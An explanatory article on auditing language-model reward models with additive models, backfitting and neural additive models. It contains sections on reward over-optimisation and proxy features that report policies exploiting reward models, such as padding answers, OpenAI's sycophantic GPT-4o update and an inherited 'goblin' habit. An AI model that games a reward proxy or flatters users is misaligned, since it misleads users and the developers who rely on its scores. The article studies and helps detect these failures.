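# Auditing a reward model with neural additive models and backfitting

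## What is a reward model, and why ask which features it relies on?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human comparisons, then use its score as the target when training the policy, the model that writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was central to the first version of ChatGPT.

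The score is only a proxy for what people want. It can depend on features that merely tend to accompany quality, such as a response's length, the number of items in its lists or how much it flatters the reader. One way to look for such features is to fit an additive model, which approximates the score as a constant plus a sum of curves, one per feature, so that an auditor can inspect each curve separately. Backfitting fits the curves in turn and repeats the cycle until they stop changing much. A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each curve. No published study appears to have fitted a neural additive model to a language reward model, so most of the evidence on how well this would work comes from related methods.

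### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and train the reward model on these choices. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In early 2023 this was most of what developers did to a model after its initial training on text. It is now one stage among several, and where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers also train directly on the result of the check. Human preferences still matter most for style and for qualities that nobody knows how to write a test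 for.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. To train it, developers need a rule that connects two scores to one human choice, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

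Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.3, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. For the difference of 1, this penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so choices the model gave a low probability move the scores most.

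Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Take any quantity b(x) that depends on the prompt alone and add it to the score of every response to that prompt:

[r(x, A) + b(x)] − [r(x, B) + b(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. One could add 5 points to all answers to a cooking question and subtract 40 from all answers to a legal question, and the model would fit the human choices exactly as well as before. More comparisons would not determine these shifts, since each compares two responses to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the shift makes no difference to the trained policy either. A policy does not choose its prompts, and the shift changes the scores of all responses to a prompt equally. Doubling all the scores,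 by contrast, preserves every ranking but increases their influence on the policy.

An audit that ignores this freedom can be badly misleading. If a reward model gives every answer to a programming question three points more than every answer to small talk, and programming answers run longer, a plot of score against length over all the responses will slope upwards, even if longer answers to any single prompt score no higher. The slope comes entirely from the score difference between the two kinds of prompt, which the comparisons never constrained and no policy can exploit. Because of equivalences like this, Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, recommend transforming a learned reward into its simplest equivalent form before interpreting it. In small grid worlds, their method restored deliberately obscured rewards to nearly their simple originals.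 It worked less well on rewards learned from comparisons, which stayed noisy.

### Over-optimisation

A moderate error in a reward model's score can do much more harm when the score is used as a target for optimisation than when it only describes responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the human labeller with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking both scores.

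They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. For both, they measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original one by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root as the distance d. The proxy score kept climbing with d. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and two formulas fitted it well:

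- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the initial gain from optimisation and β the rate at which the gain decays. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. At that point the selected responses have high proxy scores but are no better by the gold score than those of the untouched policy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

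*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The height of the peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well (it explains 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), while growth in proportion to the number of comparisons explains only 57%. On either logarithmic curve, collecting more labels of the same kind will not eliminate over-optimisation soon.

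Both experiments probably understate the problem, because they used a model to supply the true reward and so left out any gap between what annotators choose and what users need.

The problem extends beyond classic, separate reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they judge, and these do better on validation tasks than versions that only give an answer. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), that advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore weak evidence about how reliable a score will remain once a policy is trained to maximize it.

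Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF", which seems fair as a warning about learned scores in practice. But an imperfect score is not enough to make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. It ranks responses correctly even though every score is wrong, so selecting by it never hurts. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

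*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the harmful kind of error. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. It ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks informative on ordinary output. But if the rare answer's spurious score exceeds the best answer's by more than 0.75, the rare answer gets the highest reward, and strong optimisation shifts the policy towards the worst response. An auditor who sampled twenty responses from the original model would have about a one in three chance of seeing the rare answer.

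Instead of inspecting a reward model, one could train a policy on it and watch what the policy does, but Jenner and Gleave object that this is expensive and that a bad result may be the fault of either the reward or the training procedure. Watching the policy can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was often useful, but it could favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes it helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI released the update after offline evaluations and tests with a small group of users looked good, but began to withdraw it within days.

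### Length as a proxy feature

A proxy feature correlates with quality in the training data but isn't what the developers want to reward. Response length is the standard example, though it does carry some information about quality, because a longer answer has room for steps, exceptions and worked examples that a shorter one might omit. Lambert observes that average users often like longer, more complete answers, and that such answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone who evaluates them quickly. That preference is partly about substance and partly about appearance, but a comparison records only which response won.

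Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two ways a proxy can fail. In the first, longer answers really are better across the range of lengths in the training data, but the reward model extends the trend to lengths where it no longer holds. An auditor's curve of score against length could then be accurate throughout the training range and mislead only beyond it. In the second, informative answers are both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. The curve would then mislead at every length about what lengthening an answer achieves. Gao and colleagues mention that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

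The direction of the length effect also varies between models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found a length effect in every one. An older model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised such answers, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Methods that correct for length can therefore overshoot. Because proxy features are correlated with one another, these methods may also make a model rely more on another proxy.

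Some proxy features can't be justified this way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, that signal gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs for the same problem. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had selected the personality. Few auditors would have included these words in a list of features drawn up in advance.

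### Correlation, response and judgement

"The reward model relies on length" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

To test whether a reward model's score correlates with a feature, one collects responses, scores them, measures the feature and looks for a pattern. The result depends on the responses as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues state that, in the linear case, the coefficients depend on the reward, the list of features and the audit distribution, which is the set of prompts and responses under study. The same reward model can therefore yield different coefficients on different responses. These coefficients are associations, although Lamparth and colleagues call them "linear reliance".

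In the stricter sense, a reward model's reliance on a feature is how much its score would change if someone changed the feature and left everything else in the response alone. A reward model that scores only correctness doesn't rely on length, but its scores will still correlate with length wherever correct answers happen to be longer. A reward model can also rely on length when the audit shows no correlation. Suppose it gives one point per extra 100 words and two points for a correct answer, and the audit set contains short correct answers and wrong answers that are 200 words longer. The two effects cancel and the plot of score against length is flat, yet padding any answer would raise its score. OpenAI's goblin audit held the problem fixed, which removes differences between prompts, but an output with a goblin may also be more playful throughout, and that signal was meant to reward playfulness.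 Fein and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of length itself. They took a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) to each of a set of school mathematics problems, had a language model rewrite the correct answer at greater length (477 words), and checked how often each correct version outscored the incorrect one.

Measuring a reward model cannot settle whether its response to a feature is unwanted, because that judgment needs an outside standard. Fein and colleagues ask only that length make no difference to the score when correctness is the same. A developer whose users ask for detailed explanations might reasonably choose a different standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, provided a written standard for flattery by discouraging it. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the expected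 true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. They add that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are spurious, because a spurious feature and a relevant one may explain the same choices equally well.

An additive model most directly addresses correlation. It improves on a simple plot because each curve shows how the score varies with one feature after accounting for the others on the list. In the example of the padded answers, adding correctness to the list could reveal the hidden length effect if the audit set also contained some long correct answers or short wrong ones. Without correctness on the list, the length curve stays flat. Testing whether the reward model responds to length itself requires edited responses, and the people who decide what the policy is for have to judge whether it should.

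## How does backfitting split a score into one curve per feature?

For a response whose listed features have the values x₁ to xₚ, an additive model approximates the reward model's score as

score ≈ c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here c is a constant and each f is a shape function, the curve that gives one feature's contribution. If f₁ is the length curve, f₁(300) is the amount the additive model adds to the score for a 300-word response. Ordinary linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves that can bend are useful in an audit because a reward model's scores might rise with length only up to a point, and a straight line would fit a single slope to both the rise and the plateau. The main restriction is that the additive model has no interactions between features, so its length curve is the same for a response with no lists as for one with ten.

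The formula alone does not fix the height of each curve. Raising the length curve by 5 points everywhere and lowering the list curve by 5 would leave every prediction the same. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) removes this ambiguity by requiring each curve to average zero over the data. The constant c is then the average score, and a value of 0.4 on the length curve at 300 words means that this length adds 0.4 points more than length contributes on average. Centring the curves does not remove arbitrary shifts in score between prompts, so an auditor has to deal with those separately.

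An additive model avoids the difficulty of averaging over many features at once because it averages along only one at a time. Without the additive restriction, an auditor could average the scores of responses that are similar on every feature, but Friedman and Stuetzle (1980) explain in *Projection Pursuit Regression* why this stops working when there are many features. Suppose ten features vary independently and evenly over their ranges. A neighbourhood that covers a tenth of each range contains, on average, one ten-billionth of the data. To contain a tenth of the data, it has to cover about 80% of every range, and the responses in it no longer have much in common.

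A generalized additive model uses the same sum of curves to predict a transformed quantity. Hastie and Tibshirani's main example is a set of 306 breast cancer patients, where the outcome is whether the patient survived for at least five years after surgery. A probability p must lie between 0 and 1, but a sum of curves can take any value, so they modelled the log-odds instead:

log[p / (1 − p)] = c + f₁(age) + f₂(year of operation) + f₃(number of affected lymph nodes).

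Their fitting procedure, local scoring, repeatedly converts the yes-or-no outcomes into a numerical target and fits an ordinary additive model to it. Allowing curves instead of straight lines raised the share of deviance explained (the counterpart of explained variance for yes-or-no outcomes) from 7% to 13%.

The Bradley-Terry model also describes log-odds, since the log-odds that a person prefers response A to response B equal A's score minus B's. A generalized additive model is therefore the natural choice for human comparisons. An ordinary additive model is enough for the reward model's score, because that score can already be any number.

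### Origins

The oldest additive regression listed in the notes *Additive Models for Regression, Generalized Additive Models, etc* is Ezekiel's from 1924, which used a procedure very close to backfitting. Friedman and Stuetzle used the word "backfitting" for one part of a more general method that adds curves one at a time, each a function of a weighted combination of features. Backfitting meant readjusting the earlier curves after adding a new one. In an example with 500 observations from a particle physics experiment, the readjustment changed the first curve substantially. The method yields an additive model if each curve is restricted to a single feature.

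Breiman and Friedman (1982), in *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*, used a cycle of one-feature updates within a larger procedure that also transforms the outcome. Hastie and Tibshirani presented the cycle as a standalone algorithm and extended it to generalized additive models. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, then worked out which equations the cycle solves and when it converges.

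### The procedure

Applied to a reward model's scores, backfitting runs as follows.

1. Set c to the average score and every curve to zero.
2. Choose a feature, say length. From each response's score, subtract c and the current values of all the other curves. The remainder is the partial residual, the part of the score that the rest of the model leaves unexplained.
3. Smooth the partial residuals against length. The result is the new length curve.
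4. Subtract the curve's own average, so that it is centred on zero.
5. Do the same for the next feature, always using the latest version of every other curve.
6. After the last feature, return to the first, and stop once a full round barely changes any curve.

If all the other curves were already correct, the average partial residual at each length would equal the length curve, and one pass would be enough. But the other curves start at zero, so the first length curve includes some of the other features' effects. Later rounds correct this.

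The smoother in step 3 turns a scatter of points into a curve. A running mean is the simplest kind. Suppose three responses of 180, 200 and 220 words have partial residuals of 1.2, 0.6 and 1.5. A running mean over three neighbours gives the curve a height of 1.1 at 200 words. It is less accurate at the ends of the range, where there are neighbours on one side only. A running-line smoother reduces this bias by fitting a short straight line through each neighbourhood. A cubic smoothing spline instead finds the curve g that minimises

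Σ (partial residual − g(x))² + λ ∫ g″(t)² dt.

The first term penalises distance from the points, and the second penalises bending. When λ is zero, the curve passes through every point (provided no two share the same feature value), while a very large λ forces it into a straight line. For a feature with only a few categories, such as the response's language, the smoother can be the average within each category. One model can use different smoothers for different features.

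Too much smoothing would flatten a sudden drop in the score above 800 words, and too little would produce bumps that reflect the particular responses in the sample. Hastie and Tibshirani choose the amount by cross-validation, which predicts each point from a curve fitted without that point. Measuring the fit on the same points that produced the curve would always favour the roughest curve. Automatically choosing the smoothness of all the curves together is difficult with backfitting, so some newer software, such as the R package mgcv, fits the curves jointly.

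### Length and lists: a worked example

Suppose an auditor measures two features of each response, length L and list use K, and standardises them, so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is 0.6. The reward model's score, with its average subtracted, happens to be exactly

r = 1.0 L + 0.5 K.

The auditor has to recover the two coefficients from the values of L, K and r alone. The smoother here is a least-squares straight line, which keeps the arithmetic short. Because the features are standardised, the slope of that line is the average product of the feature and the partial residual. The averages of L² and K² are 1, and the average of L × K is 0.6.

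In round 1, the list curve is still zero, so the partial residual for length is the whole score. The length slope is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, which is too steep because longer responses also tend to contain more lists, and the length curve includes part of their effect. Subtracting the length curve from the score leaves r − 1.3L = −0.3L + 0.5K. The list slope is then 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, which is too shallow because part of the list effect was subtracted with the length curve.

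Round 2 starts by subtracting the new list curve from the score, which leaves 1.0L + 0.18K. The length slope falls to 1.0 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 1.108. The remainder for lists is now −0.108L + 0.5K, so the list slope rises to 0.5 − 0.108 × 0.6 = 0.435. Further rounds repeat the same arithmetic:

| Round | Length slope | Error | List slope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.300 | +0.300 | 0.320 | −0.180 |
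| 2 | 1.108 | +0.108 | 0.435 | −0.065 |
| 3 | 1.039 | +0.039 | 0.477 | −0.023 |
| 4 | 1.014 | +0.014 | 0.492 | −0.008 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

After each update, the error in the updated slope equals the error in the other slope times the correlation, with the opposite sign. A full round has two updates, so it multiplies the error by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. By round 7, the error in the length slope is below 0.001. Buja and colleagues point out that whenever backfitting fits straight lines to two features, the correlation determines how fast it converges. With a correlation of 0.95, each round would leave about 90% of the error, and reaching the same precision would take 62 rounds.

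Backfitting reaches the same final curves whichever feature it fits first, but the order affects the early rounds. If the auditor starts with lists, the first round gives slopes of 1.1 for lists and 0.64 for length. An auditor who stopped there would conclude that the score depends more on lists than on length, when the reverse is true. They could easily miss the mistake if they only checked the quality of the fit, because these two curves already reproduce 88% of the variation in the score. If the auditor starts with length, one round reproduces 97%, but the list slope is still more than a third too low. Buja and colleagues advise against using the squared error to decide when to stop, and instead track how much the curves change.

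### Marginal and partial curves

The slope of 1.3 from the first update is the slope of the marginal curve for length, which gives the average score at each length as the other features vary along with it. The final slope of 1.0 is the slope of the partial curve, which is the length curve after the model has accounted for the other features in the model. The slopes differ by 0.3 because responses one standard deviation longer than average use lists 0.6 standard deviations more than average, and each standard deviation of list use adds 0.5 points to the score (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

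The same relation holds for curves of any shape. If the score is additive in the two features, then

average score at length L = c + f₁(L) + average of f₂(K) among responses of length L.

The left-hand side is the marginal curve before centring, and f₁ is the partial curve. *Additive Models* (2013), a draft textbook chapter, derives this relation for linear regression. If list use has the same distribution at every length, the last term is constant, so the marginal and partial curves have the same shape and backfitting finishes after one round.

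Both curves describe the data correctly. The marginal curve is for predicting a response's score when only its length is known. If two responses use lists equally but differ in length by one standard deviation, the partial curve gives the right difference in score, 1.0. Adding the marginal curves counts the overlap between length and lists twice. Their slopes are 1.3 for length and 1.1 for lists, so for a response one standard deviation above average on both, their sum predicts a score 2.4 points above average, while the actual score is 1.5 points above.

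Marginal curves also change with the audit distribution. Longer responses may contain more lists in a collection of how-to guides, but fewer in a collection made up mostly of essays. If the correlation between length and lists were −0.6 instead of 0.6, the marginal slope for length would be 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, while the partial slope would still be 1.0.

In this example, the partial curve equals the reward model's reliance on length only because the score depends on just the two listed features and is exactly additive in them. An unlisted feature correlated with length would distort the curve, as correctness did in the earlier example of padded answers.

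Buja and colleagues show the difference on 330 measurements of ozone concentration, using three weather features. Two were the height and temperature of the base of a temperature inversion, a layer of warm air above cooler air. When they fitted height alone, its curve was quite different from its curve in the additive model. Height and temperature were negatively correlated, and they suggest that height had been acting as a proxy for temperature. The third feature, a pressure gradient, had no strong relationship with the other two, and its curve hardly changed.

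### The equations behind the procedure

Let a be the length slope and b the list slope. Each update in the worked example follows one of two rules, a = 1.3 − 0.6b and b = 1.1 − 0.6a. Rearranged, they form a pair of simultaneous equations:

- a + 0.6b = 1.3
- 0.6a + b = 1.1

The numbers on the right are the marginal slopes, and 0.6 is the correlation. Backfitting in effect starts from the marginal slopes and removes the part of each that is due to the other feature. Solving the two equations directly gives a = 1.0 and b = 0.5. Backfitting reaches the same answer by solving the first equation for a using the current guess for b, solving the second for b using the new a, then repeating both steps. This is the Gauss-Seidel method, a standard way to solve linear equations by repeated substitution.

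Curves lead to the same kind of equations, only many more of them. For many smoothers, including running means and splines with a fixed amount of smoothing, the height of the curve at each point is a weighted sum of the partial residuals, and the weights depend only on the feature's values. For n responses, these weights form an n × n matrix Sⱼ for feature j. Let y be the list of scores with their average subtracted, and let fⱼ now stand for the list of the curve's values at the n responses. Backfitting then looks for curves that satisfy

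fⱼ = Sⱼ(y − sum of all the other curves), for every feature j.

Buja and colleagues prove that backfitting is the Gauss-Seidel method for this system. Ten thousand responses and ten features give 100,000 equations, which would take a great deal of computation to solve directly. Backfitting needs only one smoothing operation at a time, and the computation for a spline grows in proportion to the number of responses. If every curve is a combination of a few fixed functions, as in a low-order polynomial, the system becomes much smaller and ordinary least squares can solve it without any backfitting rounds.

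The equations also show that backfitting finds the additive model with the smallest average squared difference from the score, provided the smoother returns the exact average at each value of a feature. Each update chooses the curve for one feature that minimises this difference with the other curves held fixed, so no update can make the fit worse. The squared difference is a bowl-shaped function of the curves, so once no change to a single curve can reduce it, no joint change to several curves can either. Hastie and Tibshirani therefore call the result the best additive approximation, and this holds whether or not the score is additive. With splines, backfitting minimises the squared error plus a penalty on bending, so the squared error alone can rise from one round to the next.

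The best approximation depends on the responses in the audit. Mammen, Linton and Nielsen (1999), in *The Existence and Asymptotic Properties of a Backfitting Projection Algorithm*, weight the squared difference by the density of the data, so that a close fit matters most where responses are common. The weighting doesn't affect the ideal solution if the score is exactly additive, but otherwise it can change it a lot. Friedman and Stuetzle give the product of two features as an example of a simple function that no additive model can represent. Suppose the score were L × K, with both features normally distributed. If length and list use are independent, the best additive approximation is a constant, so both curves are flat and explain none of the variation. With a correlation of 0.6, responses tend to be either long with many lists or short with few, and the product is usually positive either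 way. The best curves are then U-shaped, 0.44(L² − 1) for length and 0.44(K² − 1) for lists, and together they explain 78% of the variation. An auditor could therefore get flat curves from one set of responses and pronounced curves from another, even with the same reward model.

### Convergence

Buja and colleagues prove that backfitting always converges to a solution, for any number of features, if each smoother meets two conditions. The smoother must be symmetric, so that any two responses influence each other's smoothed values equally. Its eigenvalues must also lie between 0 and 1, so it can preserve or shrink a pattern in the data but never amplify or reverse it. Cubic smoothing splines, polynomial regression and averages within bins all meet both conditions. Running lines do not, and Buja and colleagues give an example with five observations and two features in which backfitting with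 them fails to converge.

Such failures seem to be rare. Breiman and Friedman ran their larger procedure more than a thousand times with three types of smoother and found one failure, in a "very contrived" case. Ansley and Kohn's *Convergence of the Backfitting Algorithm for Additive Models* (1994) later gave a simpler and more general proof for curves fitted with a roughness penalty. These results don't guarantee a unique solution, since strongly correlated features can allow several sets of curves to fit about equally well.

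Slow convergence is a more common problem in practice. When features are correlated, most of the delay comes from getting the average slopes right. Buja and colleagues therefore propose estimating the straight-line parts of all the curves together, by multiple regression, and using backfitting only for the bends. The curves in the length-and-lists example have no bends, so the regression would give the slopes of 1.0 and 0.5 immediately.

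Mammen and colleagues changed the smoothing step and proved that, with enough data, the error in their version shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Their proof doesn't require a limit on how strongly the features depend on one another. According to *Smooth Backfitting in GAM*, such dependence has only a weak effect on the speed and stability of this version, but a stronger one on ordinary backfitting.

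Another option is to choose data in which the features are nearly independent. *Independence-Encouraging Subsampling for Nonparametric Additive Models* (2023) selects such observations from a large dataset, then fits the curves by backfitting. The paper proves convergence for two features and leaves three or more for future work. The approach could suit an auditor with a large pool of scored responses, but selecting responses also changes the audit distribution. In the L × K example, it would turn the U-shaped curves into flat ones.

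## How does a neural additive model learn these curves?

In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues proposed using a small neural network for each curve and training all the networks together by gradient descent. Backfitting instead updates one curve at a time.

### One network per feature

If each response has 20 measured features, the model contains 20 separate networks. One takes only the length and returns a number, another takes only the number of list items, and so on. The model adds the networks' outputs to a constant and, if the outcome is a probability, passes the sum through a link function such as the logistic function.

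Agarwal and colleagues used two network designs. One has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, with 6,401 adjustable weights per feature. The other has a single layer of 1,024 units. After training, an auditor runs each network over the range of its feature and plots the centred curve. The plots show exactly how the additive model computes its output, but they describe the reward model only as well as the additive model approximates it.

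Keeping the features separate also makes single predictions easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest set of features that is enough to guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. After some preprocessing, the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while for an ordinary network it can grow exponentially.

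### Sharp jumps

Some real curves have jumps. In one set of intensive-care records, the risk of death drops sharply where a measure of blood oxygenation equals 332. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, trace this drop to missing data. Doctors seldom measure it in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Two tree-based models found the drop, while a spline turned it into a broad dip between about 300 and 600. A similar jump could appear in a reward audit if a script records an average value whenever it fails to measure a feature.

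Standard neural networks also tend towards smooth curves. A hidden unit needs a very large weight to change its output abruptly, and training reaches such weights slowly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore introduced exponential ("ExU") units, which compute

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b)),

where w and b are the trainable weight and offset, and f is an activation function. The slope is e^w, so a weight of 4 already gives a slope of about 55. With an activation that stays between 0 and 1, the unit goes from off to on over an input range of 0.018. If an auditor rescales lengths of 0 to 2,000 words to run from −1 to 1, that is 18 words.

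Agarwal and colleagues tested how well exponential units could overfit. They assigned a random probability to each of 100 evenly spaced inputs and drew 100 yes-or-no labels at each. A standard network learned a fairly smooth curve through the scatter, while a network of exponential units followed the jumps from one input to the next. The extra flexibility helped less consistently on real data, and tuning selected exponential units for only two of five datasets.

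### Penalties and ensembles

Networks this flexible can easily fit noise. The part of a reward model's score that the listed features don't explain acts like noise when fitting the curves, even though the reward model usually gives the same response the same score every time. Agarwal and colleagues use four methods to limit overfitting. Two are standard for neural networks: a penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. The other two affect how the model divides credit between features.

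The output penalty adds λ times the average squared output of the feature networks to the training loss, so a curve stays near zero unless moving it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. When features are correlated, the penalty can change the curves a lot while barely changing the fit. Suppose length and list use in the earlier example, where the score is 1.0 L + 0.5 K, have a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.6. With straight-line curves and λ = 0.2, the best slopes are 0.80 for length and 0.63 for lists. The penalty has reduced the ratio between the slopes from 2 to about 1.3, but the model reproduces 99.6% of the variation in the score. Agarwal and colleagues' tuned values of λ ranged from 0 to 0.3, depending on the dataset.

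Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks at random during training. When the length network is off, training pushes the list network to make up for its missing contribution, so the model spreads credit across correlated features. This can make predictions more robust, but an auditor who wants to know which of two features the reward model uses may prefer to train without feature dropout. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, tuning set the feature dropout rate to zero on four of five datasets.

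They also trained ensembles. For the accuracy tests, they averaged 20 models, each trained on a different random split of the data. Some plots show the curves of 100 models as thin lines over shading that indicates how much data lies at each value. Where the lines diverge, the data do not determine the curve well.

### Accuracy

In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues compared neural additive models with several alternatives. In the table, AUC measures how well a model separates positive from negative cases, with 1 as a perfect score. Error is the root mean squared error. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model built from small decision trees, while XGBoost combines trees without the additive restriction.

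| Model | Intensive-care deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | House prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

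The two additive models were about equally accurate. Compared with the unrestricted network, the neural additive model was nearly as accurate at predicting intensive-care deaths, but its error on house prices was 14% higher.

Later comparisons mostly agree that the choice among additive models makes little difference to accuracy. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, tested six of these models on 14 datasets and found that none was best overall. Chang and colleagues found that a single neural additive model, without an ensemble, did slightly worse than their own method on three datasets, and that ensembles helped exponential units most. More seriously, Zhang and colleagues found the networks' curves on a lending dataset so uneven that they questioned how interpretable the model was.

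### Joint training and backfitting

Backfitting and joint gradient descent fit the same class of models, and they reach the same predictions if both fully minimise the same squared error. They produce different models when stopped early.

With the original correlation of 0.6, one round of backfitting gave slopes of 1.3 for length and 0.32 for lists. Joint training also starts from flat lines, but it computes the residuals once per step and adjusts both slopes from them. If each step moves a slope by 1% of the slope still present in the residuals, the results are:

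| Steps | Length slope | List slope | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 95% |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 99.7% |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |

Stopping gradient descent before it converges makes the effects of correlated features look too similar. The model quickly learns the combined effect of length and lists, which accounts for most of the variation, but only slowly learns how much each contributes. Agarwal and colleagues stop training when predictions on held-out data no longer improve, and the model may still have these individual contributions wrong at that point.

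Two training runs of a neural additive model can end with different curves if they start from different weights, because the squared error is bowl-shaped as a function of the curves but not as a function of the network weights.

The R package *neuralGAM* (Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo, 2025) fits the networks by backfitting. It follows the usual cycle, but instead of applying a smoother, it trains the feature's network on the partial residuals for one pass through the data. Joint training is more common, partly because it can use standard deep-learning software and extends easily to several outputs. For instance, an auditor could fit several reward models together and let them share parts of each curve. In Agarwal and colleagues' test with six related artificial tasks and 2,500 training examples, sharing reduced the average squared error by 34%.

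### Explainable boosting machines

The explainable boosting machine is closer to backfitting. In *InterpretML* (2019), Nori, Jenkins and colleagues describe a procedure that visits the features in rotation:

1. Subtract the model's current prediction from every score.
2. Fit a small decision tree to these residuals, using one feature only. The tree divides the feature's range into a few intervals and predicts the average residual in each.
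3. Add a small fraction of the tree to that feature's curve.
4. Move to the next feature, and repeat the cycle thousands of times.

The tree serves as backfitting's smoother. Backfitting subtracts only the other features' curves and then replaces the feature's own curve completely, while boosting subtracts every curve and adds a small correction. Because the corrections are small, the order of the features hardly matters. As with gradient descent, a run that stops too soon will divide credit too evenly between correlated features.

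The finished curve is a step function, which the software stores as a lookup table. It can represent a jump at 800 words without any special units, but it can also contain small, meaningless steps. The software reduces these by averaging many models trained on different subsets of the data. If 100,000 responses are split evenly among 255 intervals, each interval holds about 390. If the unexplained part of the score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average in an interval has a standard error of about 0.05 points, so a lone step of that size is too small to interpret.

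*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets and finds no significant difference in performance between the explainable boosting machine and two unrestricted tree methods, XGBoost and LightGBM.

### Trees, waves and priors

Chang and colleagues' method, NODE-GAM, builds each curve from decision trees that gradient descent can train. Each tree starts with a soft mixture of features, which sharpens during training until only one feature remains. Connections between trees remain only if the trees use the same feature. The curves can jump abruptly, like a boosting machine's, but NODE-GAM needs one training run instead of an ensemble. On five datasets with more than 500,000 rows, its error was on average 0.5% lower than the boosting machine's.

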